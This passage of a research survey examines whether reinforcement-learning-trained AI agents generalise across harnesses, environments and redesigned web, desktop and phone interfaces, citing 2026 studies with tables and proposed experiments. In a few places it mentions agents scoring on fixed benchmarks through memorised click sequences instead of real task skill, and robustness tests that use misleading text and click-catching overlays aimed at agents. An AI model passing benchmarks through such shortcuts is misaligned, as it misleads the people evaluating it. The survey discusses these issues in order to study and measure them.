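Tool names are only one part of a harness, which also determines the instructions, the layout of results and how much of the history the model can read. Developers often train models in a particular harness on purpose. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* attributes part of the improvement in products such as Claude Code and Codex to training models like Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their own harnesses. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use. Dependence on a harness matters only when a customer connects the model to a different one.

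Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance agents lose when they move to a different harness. They divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the form of the results, the handling of history and the required workflow. Each part had three versions, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The three tool interfaces used the original tool names, synonyms and meaningless names, and the last two also included extra tools that did nothing.

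The researchers trained one copy of a model in the basic harness and another across 18 harnesses, with the same amount of reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on office-style tasks with files. The unseen harnesses are 18 other combinations.

| Training | Basic harness | Unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8 | 37.6 |
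| Basic harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one harness scored nearly 12 points lower in unseen harnesses, but still 13 points higher there than the untrained model, so most of what it learned was useful in other harnesses. Across two model sizes, two training algorithms and three benchmarks, training in one harness lowered the score in Claude Code in only two of 12 cases, by about one point each.

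Training across 18 harnesses almost eliminated the performance drop on unseen combinations of harness parts and barely reduced performance in the basic harness. However, every version of every part had appeared in training, so Claude Code is a better test of transfer. The advantage of training across harnesses was 3.6 points there, compared with 10.5 on the unseen combinations.

Comparing against the basic harness may also overstate the value of variety. When Bai and colleagues trained a smaller model in each of four single harnesses, the basic one gave the worst results. Averaged over three benchmarks in Claude Code, the model scored 28.6 after training in the basic harness, 36.1 after the best single harness and 37.2 after all 18. The best single harness had synonyms, useless extra tools, cluttered results and compulsory planning. Much of the benefit in Claude Code might therefore come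 from practice in a more difficult harness, which would fit Liu and colleagues' case for demanding environments. On the unseen combinations, training in all 18 had a clearer lead, at 40.9 compared with 35.8.

With the same amount of training, agents trained on all 243 harnesses did worse than those trained on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. Training on a random set of 18 also worked less well than training on the chosen set, in which every pair of versions from different parts appeared equally often.

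### Other evidence on several harnesses

Other projects from 2026 support the same conclusion. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares training in a harness called ZeroClaw with training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together, using the same tasks. Training in ZeroClaw alone raised scores by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three raised them by 9.5 and 20.3, but the model had then trained in both harnesses. The mixed training also led to a higher score in ZeroClaw than training there alone. This result is more informative, because it means practice in the other two harnesses taught the model something it could use in ZeroClaw.

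There may be better methods than simply training on a mix of harnesses. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model to retain, in its ordinary harness, abilities that it shows in variants of that harness. The trained four-billion-parameter model did better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than one trained on a fixed mixture, but it still scored lower there than in its training harness.

Mixing harnesses can also skew GRPO's comparisons between attempts, because those in an easier harness will look better for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. *ClawGym II* (2026), which mixes OpenClaw and Claude Code in one training run, avoids this by comparing attempts only within the same harness.

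Commercial harnesses are also hard to vary in a controlled way, because their parts depend on one another and their safeguards and long instructions steer the model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) therefore builds many small harnesses from one minimal design, so that it can change one mechanism at a time. The Laguna developers instead included trajectories from three outside harnesses in the imitation stage, and report better generalisation in internal tests.

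### A test for reinforcement learning

None of these experiments shows whether reinforcement learning teaches an agent what its tools do. Kim and colleagues changed the tool names but did not use meaningless symbols or train a matching model by imitation. Bai and colleagues changed the names together with four other parts of the harness.

A decisive experiment would train three copies of one model on the same tasks. The first would learn by reinforcement learning with fixed tool names. The second would also learn by reinforcement learning, but with new names drawn for each task. The third would learn by imitating trajectories that use the fixed names. The experiment would then test all three copies and the untrained model with the original names, synonyms, symbols, and names swapped between tools.

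Swapping the names of two tools would be the most revealing test. In a mock shop, "search" would press a button and "click" would run a search, with the swap explained in the tool descriptions. An agent that relied on the names would use "click" to open a product and get a page of search results. The untrained model would sometimes make this mistake too, because the words have ordinary meanings, so the test should measure how much training changes the frequency of the mistake.

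If the first copy, trained with fixed names, kept about as much of its gain as the second, reinforcement learning would have taught it to use the descriptions. If only the second kept its gain, the first would have learned the names. The experiment should include several model sizes and training algorithms, since Kim and colleagues' two models scored nearly the same after GRPO until the names changed.

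## Does training in one environment help or harm performance in another?

Researchers disagree about whether training an agent in one environment, such as a mock shop, makes it better or worse in another, such as a simulated kitchen. Unlike renaming a tool or changing the harness, moving between such environments also changes the task.

### The expectation that reinforcement learning generalises

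Much of this research tests the claim in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training by imitation, with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other is street navigation, where the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left".

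The researchers first trained a Llama model by imitation, then continued from that checkpoint with either more imitation or reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation for each. In the text version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further imitation cut it to 1.3%. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further imitation cut it to 3.4%.

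Random guessing among the relative directions should get more than 1.3% of steps right, so the imitating model was probably still answering with compass directions. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of the same kind of failure in Sokoban. Success collapsed when they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with numbers. They then built a "fake" environment whose prompt asked for numbers but whose program accepted only the old words. The models did about as well there as on the original puzzles, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instruction.

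Using random words as action names during training, and explaining them in each prompt, greatly improved success with unfamiliar names. Demonstrations with written reasoning also helped with harder puzzles. But those demonstrations came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so their best results depended on reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

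*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same total number of attempts. It generalised better when the examples also came from a careful mix of sources. The original contrast between the methods therefore partly reflects the data researchers gave each one.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many such comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it acquires new ones. Chu and colleagues also changed the rules only within a single task. Their result gives some reason to expect reinforcement learning to transfer to other environments, but they did not test this.

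### Training in one of five environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues, at Fudan University and elsewhere, tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each agent in all five environments, with eight attempts at every task. The table gives the larger model's average scores out of 100, with held-in scores in parentheses.

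| Tested in | No further training | Trained in WebShop | Trained in SearchQA | Trained in TextCraft | Trained in ALFWorld | Trained in BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.59 | (86.50) | 47.07 | 38.30 | 34.31 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 33.28 | (46.12) | 32.19 | 29.59 | 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 40.75 | 35.25 | (80.88) | 36.13 | 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 24.13 | 16.75 | 31.50 | (92.00) | 28.13 |
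| BabyAI | 67.00 | 79.21 | 80.33 | 77.95 | 72.91 | (88.79) |
| Average held-out change | – | +4.75 | +5.91 | +6.65 | +3.13 | −3.23 |

Across both models, agents gained about 15 to 79 points in the environments they were trained on. In environments held out of training, the smaller model gained an average of only 3.32 points and the larger one 3.44, although 28 of the 40 held-out scores rose. Most of what the agents learned therefore helped only in the training environment, but it usually did no harm in others.

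The larger model's average held-out gain depends heavily on one test, BabyAI. Training in any of the four other environments raised its BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points, and these four gains make up about three-fifths of the total. Without them, the average would be 1.65 points. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, so an agent might improve there merely by getting better at following a turn-by-turn format.

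ALFWorld and SearchQA benefited least. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checks on actions and little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives the agent no hint about what to change.

Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. This shows that the agent learned more than how to do easy tasks, but a test in the training environment cannot rule out a shortcut.

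### How search practice helped with shopping

Training in SearchQA produced the largest held-out gain, raising the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. The smaller model's score rose from 15.30 to 22.97.

Xi and colleagues explain the gain by comparing two attempts at the same WebShop task. The original model pasted the whole request into the search box, got many irrelevant products and chose one from the wrong category. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details, picked out the relevant information from the results and bought the right product.

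This explanation is plausible because searching WebShop for the exact text of a request often fails to find the right product. But one pair of attempts is not enough to tell how much of the gain came from this. Practice with the "search" command, which both environments have, may also have helped.

The benefit was also much smaller in the other direction, as WebShop training raised the larger model's SearchQA score by only about two points. This may be because a shopper can succeed with one good query, whereas a difficult question may require several. In one SearchQA attempt, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly identical searches, while the agent trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer.

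### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 possible ordered pairs. The model mostly kept what it had learned first. After the second stage, its score in the first environment had dropped by two points on average and by nine at most. For example, after training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.32 in WebShop, compared with 86.50 before the second stage.

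In 15 of the 20 cases in the paper's detailed results, agents that had first trained in another environment scored lower in the second environment than agents trained only there. The average difference was 2.3 points. The paper nevertheless describes their performance as matching or exceeding that of agents trained only in the second environment.

The order of training affected performance in environments that the agent had not trained in. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.63, while the reverse order gave 25.00. Training in all five environments in sequence gave results comparable to training on a random mixture of them, and the order made little difference to the final scores, though the researchers tried only a few of the 120 possible orders.

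In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the order of training environments mattered. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in six negotiation environments, each scored from 0 to 1. Training it to haggle over Craigslist listings raised its score in Marketplace, another price negotiation, from 0.174 to 0.491. Training it to schedule meetings in Calendar lowered its Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and its score in job negotiations from 0.479 to 0.311.

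Similar tasks therefore helped each other in this study, although the Craigslist agent had also imitated example negotiations before reinforcement learning. Based on these results, the researchers put Calendar first in the training order so that later stages could repair any damage. This order produced a final average score of 0.627 across the six environments, compared with 0.584 for a random order and 0.562 for an order designed to be bad. The study tested only these three orders, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

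### Why BabyAI training hurt shopping

In the worst result of Xi and colleagues' experiment, training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. The researchers argue that this happened because the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions during training, became worse at long-term reasoning and then failed to produce valid actions in environments without such a list.

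Such dependence is plausible because lists of valid actions can help a great deal. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested the same seven-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld before any training. It succeeded in 11.48% of attempts with a list and 0.02% without one. Without the list, 98% of its steps produced no executable action.

But several of Xi and colleagues' own results fit the explanation poorly:

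- The smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same BabyAI training.
- The larger model's scores rose slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, neither of which lists the valid actions at every step.
- An agent that trained in WebShop before BabyAI lost almost nothing in WebShop, going from 86.50 to 86.38. If BabyAI training had made agents generally dependent on a list, this one should have suffered too.

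The two-stage results suggest that search practice matters. BabyAI training lowered WebShop scores by 2.7 points in an agent that had already trained in SearchQA, but by 15.3 points in one that had trained in TextCraft. After BabyAI training had lowered an agent's WebShop score, further training in SearchQA brought it back up to 33.71, while training in TextCraft or ALFWorld left it below 18. BabyAI may therefore have weakened a search skill that was not yet well established. This would be closer to forgetting than to dependence on a list, though it does not explain why the smaller model improved.

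A 2026 Stanford course project directly tested the effect of listing the valid actions. The students trained two copies of the three-billion-parameter model in BabyAI using GRPO, with the same data and settings. One copy received the list at every step, while the other received only general examples of the action format at the start.

| Training | BabyAI score with the list | BabyAI score without the list | ALFWorld success |
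|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.188 | 1.3% |
| List at every step | 0.321 | 0.273 | 1.3% |
| Examples only | 0.323 | 0.281 | 1.3% |

Students trained two copies of an agent in BabyAI, one with a list of valid actions and one without. Both copies improved equally in BabyAI, and ALFWorld success stayed at 1.3% for both. When the list was removed, the copy trained with it lost less performance than the untrained model did. Adding a list of valid actions to ALFWorld did not help either copy. The students concluded that the list does not cause the poor transfer, and that the agent had learned to act on the nearest plausible object. In one ALFWorld attempt, the agent had to heat an apple but picked up a potato and tried to use that.

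The strongest evidence here is that the agent could still complete tasks in BabyAI without the list. The ALFWorld comparison is much weaker. A success rate of 1.3% is one game out of 80, so the score could hardly fall, and the test could easily miss a small improvement. In about 9% of such tests, a copy whose true success rate had risen to 5% would still win at most one game. The untrained model also failed nearly every game, so the potato mistake does not show what the agent learned from BabyAI training.

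The students' project weakens the list explanation but does not refute it. They trained each copy once, and its BabyAI score rose by only about 0.05. Xi and colleagues' model of the same size gained almost 25 points out of 100, so any dependence on the list had more opportunity to develop in their model. The project did not test the seven-billion-parameter model or WebShop, where the disputed drop occurred.

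The missing experiment is to train the larger model in BabyAI with and without the list, several times each, and then test every copy in WebShop. If only the copies trained with the list got worse, Xi and colleagues would be right about the cause. If both groups got worse, something else about BabyAI would be responsible.

### Why two studies of transfer disagree

Xi and colleagues found mostly small gains in other environments, whereas Liu and colleagues at Meta found mostly losses. The contrast is clearest for WebShop and ALFWorld, which both studies used.

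| | Xi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Starting point | Original instruction-tuned models | Checkpoints with earlier training in WebShop or in several of the environments |
| Measure | Average score over eight attempts per task | Success rate, averaged over four saved versions and three training runs |
| Other test environments | SearchQA, TextCraft, BabyAI | Sokoban, SciWorld |
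| WebShop score after ALFWorld training | 15.30 → 21.86 (3B); 28.59 → 34.31 (7B) | 34.4 → 15.2; 38.3 → 30.5 |
| ALFWorld score after WebShop training | 13.19 → 23.06 (3B); 26.56 → 24.13 (7B) | 25.8 → 10.8; 21.9 → 17.0 |

The starting point probably explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues' first checkpoint had already been trained on WebShop for 20 steps, so it had a recently learned skill that it could lose. The original Qwen models had no such training, and practice in any interactive environment may have taught them basic skills they lacked.

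But agents do not always lose a recently learned skill. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in WebShop and then ALFWorld, its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 85.99. That agent had trained in WebShop until its performance levelled off, which may have made the skill last longer than 20 steps of training would. Qwen and Llama models may also respond differently to the same training.

The result could also depend on the measure used. Because WebShop gives partial credit, an agent's average reward can rise while its success rate falls, as happened in the original WebShop experiments. A study that reported only the average reward would have recorded this as an improvement.

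To find out which difference matters most, researchers could train both models from both kinds of starting point and report average rewards as well as success rates. If the losses appeared only in models with earlier WebShop training, the two studies would be compatible, because one would have measured how well agents keep a skill and the other mainly how they acquire one.

### When an agent solves fewer tasks in several attempts

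Average scores can also hide a drop in the range of tasks an agent can solve. Researchers check for this by comparing pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, with pass@8, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in eight attempts.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of ten puzzles. Its pass@1 is 20%, and its expected pass@8 is about 83%, because eight attempts at a puzzle usually include a success. After training, it always solves three of the puzzles and never solves the other seven, so its pass@1 has risen to 30% and its pass@8 has fallen to 30%.

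In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, a grid game where the player must avoid holes. They trained four small models by reinforcement learning in each game. The table gives percentage success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Game | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 |
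| FrozenLake | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Sudoku | 1.6 → 0.0 | 11.3 → 0.0 |

Across the four models and three games, pass@1 rose in nine of the 12 cases, while pass@8 fell in seven and rose in three. FrozenLake was the only game where pass@8 fell for all four models. In Sokoban, it fell for two models and rose for the other two. In ALFWorld and WebShop, pass@8 rose greatly.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the boards, written as rows of symbols, are unfamiliar to models trained mostly on ordinary language. Before reinforcement learning, they therefore had the models practise describing the current board and predicting the next one. With this preparation, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a pass@1 of 59.8% and a pass@8 of 69.5% in Sokoban. But the skill did not carry over to FrozenLake, where the Sokoban-trained model's pass@1 was 15.9%, compared with 17.2% for the original model.

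Except in that last test, the models were trained and tested in the same game, so the narrowing is not evidence of negative transfer. It does suggest one way transfer could suffer, because an agent that has settled on a single approach has fewer alternatives to try when that approach fails in a new environment.

Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that reinforcement learning expanded the range of tasks an agent could solve when those tasks required combining tools. The trained agent's advantage over the original model grew as both made more attempts, so it could solve tasks that the original could not. Training by imitation on matching data reduced the range.

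### Telling a shortcut from forgetting

In all the cases described here where training in one environment reduced performance in another, there is too little evidence to show the cause. Four measurements would help distinguish whether the BabyAI agent got worse at shopping because of a shortcut or because of forgetting.

| Measurement in WebShop | Result that suggests a shortcut | Result that suggests forgetting |
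|---|---|---|
| Add a list of valid actions | The trained agent recovers much more than the original model gains | Little recovery |
| Classify the wrong actions | One habit from BabyAI keeps recurring | Varied mistakes, such as poor queries and missed requirements |
| Allow 64 attempts per task | The agent solves about as many tasks as before BabyAI training | It solves far fewer tasks |
| Retrain briefly in WebShop | The old score returns after a few steps | Recovery takes about as long as learning the skill did at first |

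No single row would settle the question, but agreement between several would be more convincing. An agent with a very strong habit could fail all 64 attempts even though it still had the skill, and brief retraining could either break a habit or restore a partly forgotten skill. Lin and colleagues' fake environment gives clearer evidence because it rewards the old behaviour directly, but it requires two versions of the same task and is hard to use for comparing a grid world with a shop.

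Che and colleagues also measured how often an agent's actions fail and how often it repeats a cycle of actions. An increase in either would show that the agent was having trouble with the interface, but the cause could be a habit learned in BabyAI or forgotten commands. The content of the failed actions is therefore more informative than their number.

Gains also need to be compared with a control. Che and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model to predict what would happen next in ALFWorld, and in one version they gave rewards at random. When the model was given a list of valid actions, its success rate rose from 11.48% to 30.41% with random rewards and to 37.30% with rewards for correct predictions. The randomly rewarded model also repeated itself much less. Much of the improvement therefore did not require rewards that carried information about the environment.

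To find out what SearchQA training contributed to shopping performance, researchers could train one copy of the model in SearchQA with its normal reward and another with random rewards, then test both in WebShop. If both improved equally, the gain would reflect a general effect of training, such as fewer repeated actions. If the normally rewarded copy improved much more, it would have learned something from answering questions that also helps with shopping.

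## Do web and desktop agents cope when a familiar page or program changes?

When a shopping website that an agent knows is redesigned, the agent's task stays the same, so the change should be easier to handle than a move to a simulated kitchen. Small models often perform much worse after such a redesign, while the performance of the strongest models drops far less. Only experiments that compare a model before and after training can show whether training caused the weakness, and there are few of them.

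### What an agent can memorise on a screen

Many web and desktop agents receive a screenshot and reply with coordinates, such as a click 900 pixels from the left and 640 from the top. If a mock shop always has its "Buy" button there, an agent can earn the same reward by learning to click at that point as by learning to look for the label. The learned click will miss if the button moves.

The agent can memorise other fixed features in the same way. If "Export" is always the third item in a menu, it can pick the third item without reading the label. If every attempt starts on the home page with an empty basket, it never has to check where it is or what the basket contains. If nothing varies, it can learn a fixed sequence of clicks that solves the task without using what the screen shows.

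Training environments often reward these rules because a program resets the environment to the same state before each attempt, so a sequence of clicks that worked once will usually work again. Resetting is still useful because it keeps one attempt from affecting the next and lets GRPO compare attempts fairly.

### A script that never looks at the screen

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (May 2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta measured how often replaying a memorised sequence of actions completes a task. For each task, they recorded the actions from a successful attempt by a leading model. A script of about one megabyte then repeated those actions without reading the screen.

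| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld, 96 of its 201 phone tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld, the researchers' own phone benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from one fixed state, while DigiWorld changes it. The script can beat the model it copies because it needs only one success per task. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ and the researchers record $k$ attempts, the script's chance of success in a fully predictable environment is

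$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

This is the model's expected pass@k. With enough attempts, the script's score would approach 100% on any fixed benchmark where the model has some chance of completing each task. D'Oro and colleagues therefore advise against using pass@k to judge how reliable such agents are. A failed attempt on a real computer can leave lasting changes, so the first attempt matters to the user.

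The experiment shows that a script can succeed in a fixed environment by copying a sequence of actions, but it doesn't show that trained agents have learned to rely on this. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find each sequence before the script could copy it, and it solved 45.7% of DigiWorld tasks, where copied clicks rarely work. The researchers conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether the right sequence of actions is known, but this goes too far as a description of the models.

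Replay can also be useful if the software checks the screen. *EchoPath* (2026) deliberately replays recorded procedures, but first finds each target on the current screen and corrects the coordinates. In its tests on real computer tasks, this cut median token use by more than 90%.

### One payment in many versions

DigiWorld has 15 Android apps and 387 types of task, such as sending money through a payment app. Before each attempt at this task, a program chooses the amount and the recipient. It then loads a set of user data, a visual theme and a starting screen, each from about ten options. Automatic checks have already removed versions where the payment would be impossible or the task would already be complete.

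The agent sees a screenshot and taps and types as a person would. To pay Alice, it might have to find her among three contacts in light mode in one attempt, and among 50 contacts in dark mode in the next. A tap recorded in the first attempt would probably hit the wrong name in the second. A database query checks whether the right payment went through. The tasks have over 3.2 million such versions in total. The script succeeded mainly on simple navigation, such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

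In April 2026, D'Oro and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are among the newest models tested this way. They compared pairs of task versions that differed in one feature. Claude's success rate changed by an average of 19 percentage points when the details of the request changed, 17 when the user data changed, 16 when the theme changed and 14 when the starting screen changed.

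Those averages ignore whether success rose or fell, and they partly reflect chance. If an agent tried two identical versions of a task three times each, with a 50% chance of success on every try, its success rates would differ by 31 percentage points on average. The paper estimates that the true variation between versions of a task has a standard deviation of only about five points. That estimate is rough, because the paper's figure for noise is larger than the total variation it observed. Still, the results suggest that leading models cope fairly well with these changes.

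### Advice for testing agents

D'Oro and colleagues recommend five properties for a benchmark:

- The checker reads the program's internal state, so it does not have to judge from screenshots.
- The apps look and behave like real ones.
- Automatic checks confirm that each version is possible, consistent and not already solved.
- The environment runs without live services and resets exactly.
- Several features vary independently, such as data, appearance and starting screen.

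None of the ten existing benchmarks they examined has all five. Half of the benchmarks, including OSWorld, vary nothing, and four vary only one feature.

They also warn that a few attempts can give false confidence. If an agent fails all three attempts, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, which they recommend, puts the true success rate anywhere from 0% to 56%. In their simulations with three attempts per version, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

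For a whole benchmark, they estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling tasks, versions and attempts from the results. In simulations, the interval contained the true score 17% of the time when they resampled only the attempts, and 95% of the time when they resampled all three.

### Eight versions of six apps

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) is the only existing benchmark that varies several features independently. It has six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, and researchers can generate thousands of versions of each by editing a settings file. In November 2025, the team reported more than 10,000 runs with seven agents on 15 short tasks. They used eight versions: the default, three that changed the appearance, and four that changed the content.

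The table gives the lowest and highest average success rates for four of the agents. All of them are now old models.

| Agent | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2% (German text, or text meant to mislead agents) | 29% (black and white) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (hard-to-read font) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German text) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (default) | 84% (hard-to-read font) |

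The paper's best-known figure is that Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 4% to 63% across versions. This range is higher than the one in the table because it excludes tasks that the agent failed in every version. In both ranges, the success rate on the best version was more than ten times the rate on the worst.

The two stronger agents' performance varied much less, and GPT-4o did worst in the default version. But OpenApps cannot show whether training caused any of these differences, because the agents had not practised in these apps and the default version was no more familiar to them than the others.

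### Three reasons for a lower score

One OpenApps task shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, had to remove a saved place from the map app. It succeeded in 93% of attempts with the default version, 100% in black and white, and 0% with either the dark theme or long descriptions.

The agent may have had trouble seeing the screen. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme has too little contrast. Across several tasks, however, the agent succeeded 61% of the time with the dark theme on a 1280 by 720 pixel screen, close to its 63% with the default theme. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, its success rate with the dark theme fell to 6%. Low contrast alone cannot explain the drop, because the colours were the same on both screens.

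The change may also have made the task harder. For example, long descriptions can push the saved place down the page, so the agent has to scroll. Or UI-TARS may have learned in earlier training where such buttons usually are, which would be a shortcut. Testing each explanation would require a different control.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception | Give the agent the same page as text | The drop is just as large |
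| A harder task | Test people, or an agent trained on the changed version | They do as well as on the original |
| A learned shortcut | Test the same model before training | It loses just as much |

Many robustness tests lack these controls. *AgentHijack* (2026) adds pop-ups, minimised windows and network errors, and *RealGUINoise* (2026) adds small text, faint colours and invisible overlays that catch the user's clicks. Even an agent that doesn't rely on shortcuts could fail under any of these conditions.

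Trained agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to layout. Chen, Tao and colleagues reported in *RiskWebWorld* (April 2026) that models specialised for screens often completed none of the benchmark's tasks on live websites, while the best general models completed nearly half. The specialised models chose the wrong kind of action or made up its inputs, which suggests they had trouble with the harness.

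### Zooming out before and after training

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, April 2026) compared three related models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a version of it with extensive further training on screens, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS after GRPO training that rewarded accurate clicks. Each model had to click one element on each of 390 archived web pages. Some instructions named the element, while others gave its position, such as "the button above 'Email'". The researchers then shrank the pages to 70% of normal size.

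| Model | Element named | Position described |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% → 83.6% | 45.0% → 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% → 84.9% | 35.0% → 29.6% |
| GTA1 | 92.8% → 89.2% | 65.8% → 57.8% |

Some clicks landed where the target had been at normal size, as they would if the agent had memorised its position, but the paper does not report how many. Shrinking a page also cuts each button's area by about half, so part of the loss may come from the buttons being harder to hit. Unreadable text is a less likely cause, because shrinking only the text caused no significant loss in any of 12 tests, although this change was milder.

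Training does not seem to have made the models much more fragile. The losses were somewhat larger after training, but each loss has a sampling error of about two points. GTA1 kept most of its advantage over the original model. Its lead went from 5.9 points at normal size to 5.6 on the smaller pages when the instruction named the element, and from 20.8 to 17.7 when the instruction described a position. This is a comparison of published models rather than a controlled experiment, and the original Qwen model had already trained on some examples of agents using screens.

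### Training on one version of a website

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, March 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can cause fragility. Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different periods. The tasks and data stay the same across versions, but the layout, the code and some of the steps change. For example, an old version may have its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one may show pop-up advertisements.

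Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned small models on a stronger model's successful trajectories from either one version of the sites or several. The table gives Qwen3-4B's success rates in percent, with the site versions used for training in parentheses.

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
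| Version 1 | (23.0) | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | (20.1) | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | (31.7) | (30.4) | (31.7) | (31.3) | (31.0) | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 barely changed the score on that version but cut the score on version 5 from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training on version 5 did the reverse.

This experiment has controls for two of the three causes. The agents read each page as a text list of its elements, so poor vision cannot explain the drop. People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version, so no version was harder for them. A version could still be harder for a model, but comparing the two agents deals with that too. If $s_{ab}$ is the success rate of an agent trained on version $a$ and tested on version $b$, the average advantage of being tested on the familiar version is

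$$H = \frac{(s_{11} - s_{15}) + (s_{55} - s_{51})}{2}$$

Each version counts once positively and once negatively, so a difference in difficulty that affects both agents equally cancels out. $H$ is 9.9 points for Qwen3-4B, 4.2 for the variant of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length, and 6.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three models therefore learned something that worked better in the version they were trained on.

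Whether the training was harmful overall depended on the model. Training on a single version raised Llama's score from 1% or less to at least 7% in every version. The reasoning variant of Qwen got worse in every version, including the one it trained on, which looks more like general damage than a shortcut. Only the ordinary Qwen3-4B kept its score in the version it trained on while its scores fell sharply in the others.

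The experiment's percentages fit a test of 103 goals with three attempts each, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Ishmam and Marino did not sort the failures by type, so it is unclear which habits the agents carried over. The agents trained on five versions also had about five times as many examples, which may explain part of their higher scores. All the agents learned by imitation, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

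Poor vision matters when agents work from images. Ishmam and Marino tested Qwen3-VL-8B without further training, giving it either the text of each page or a screenshot with numbered marks on the elements. Its success rate ranged from 19.4% to 27.5% across the six versions with text, and from 2.6% to 21.4% with screenshots. Researchers who tested only with screenshots could easily mistake the effects of poor vision for a learned shortcut.

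### Phone agents in unfamiliar apps

Developers often train and test phone agents in the same apps. *UI-Voyager* (2026), for example, trained on over 7,000 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses real Android apps, and also reported its results on that benchmark. Such a score cannot show whether the agent would work in a different calendar or notes app.

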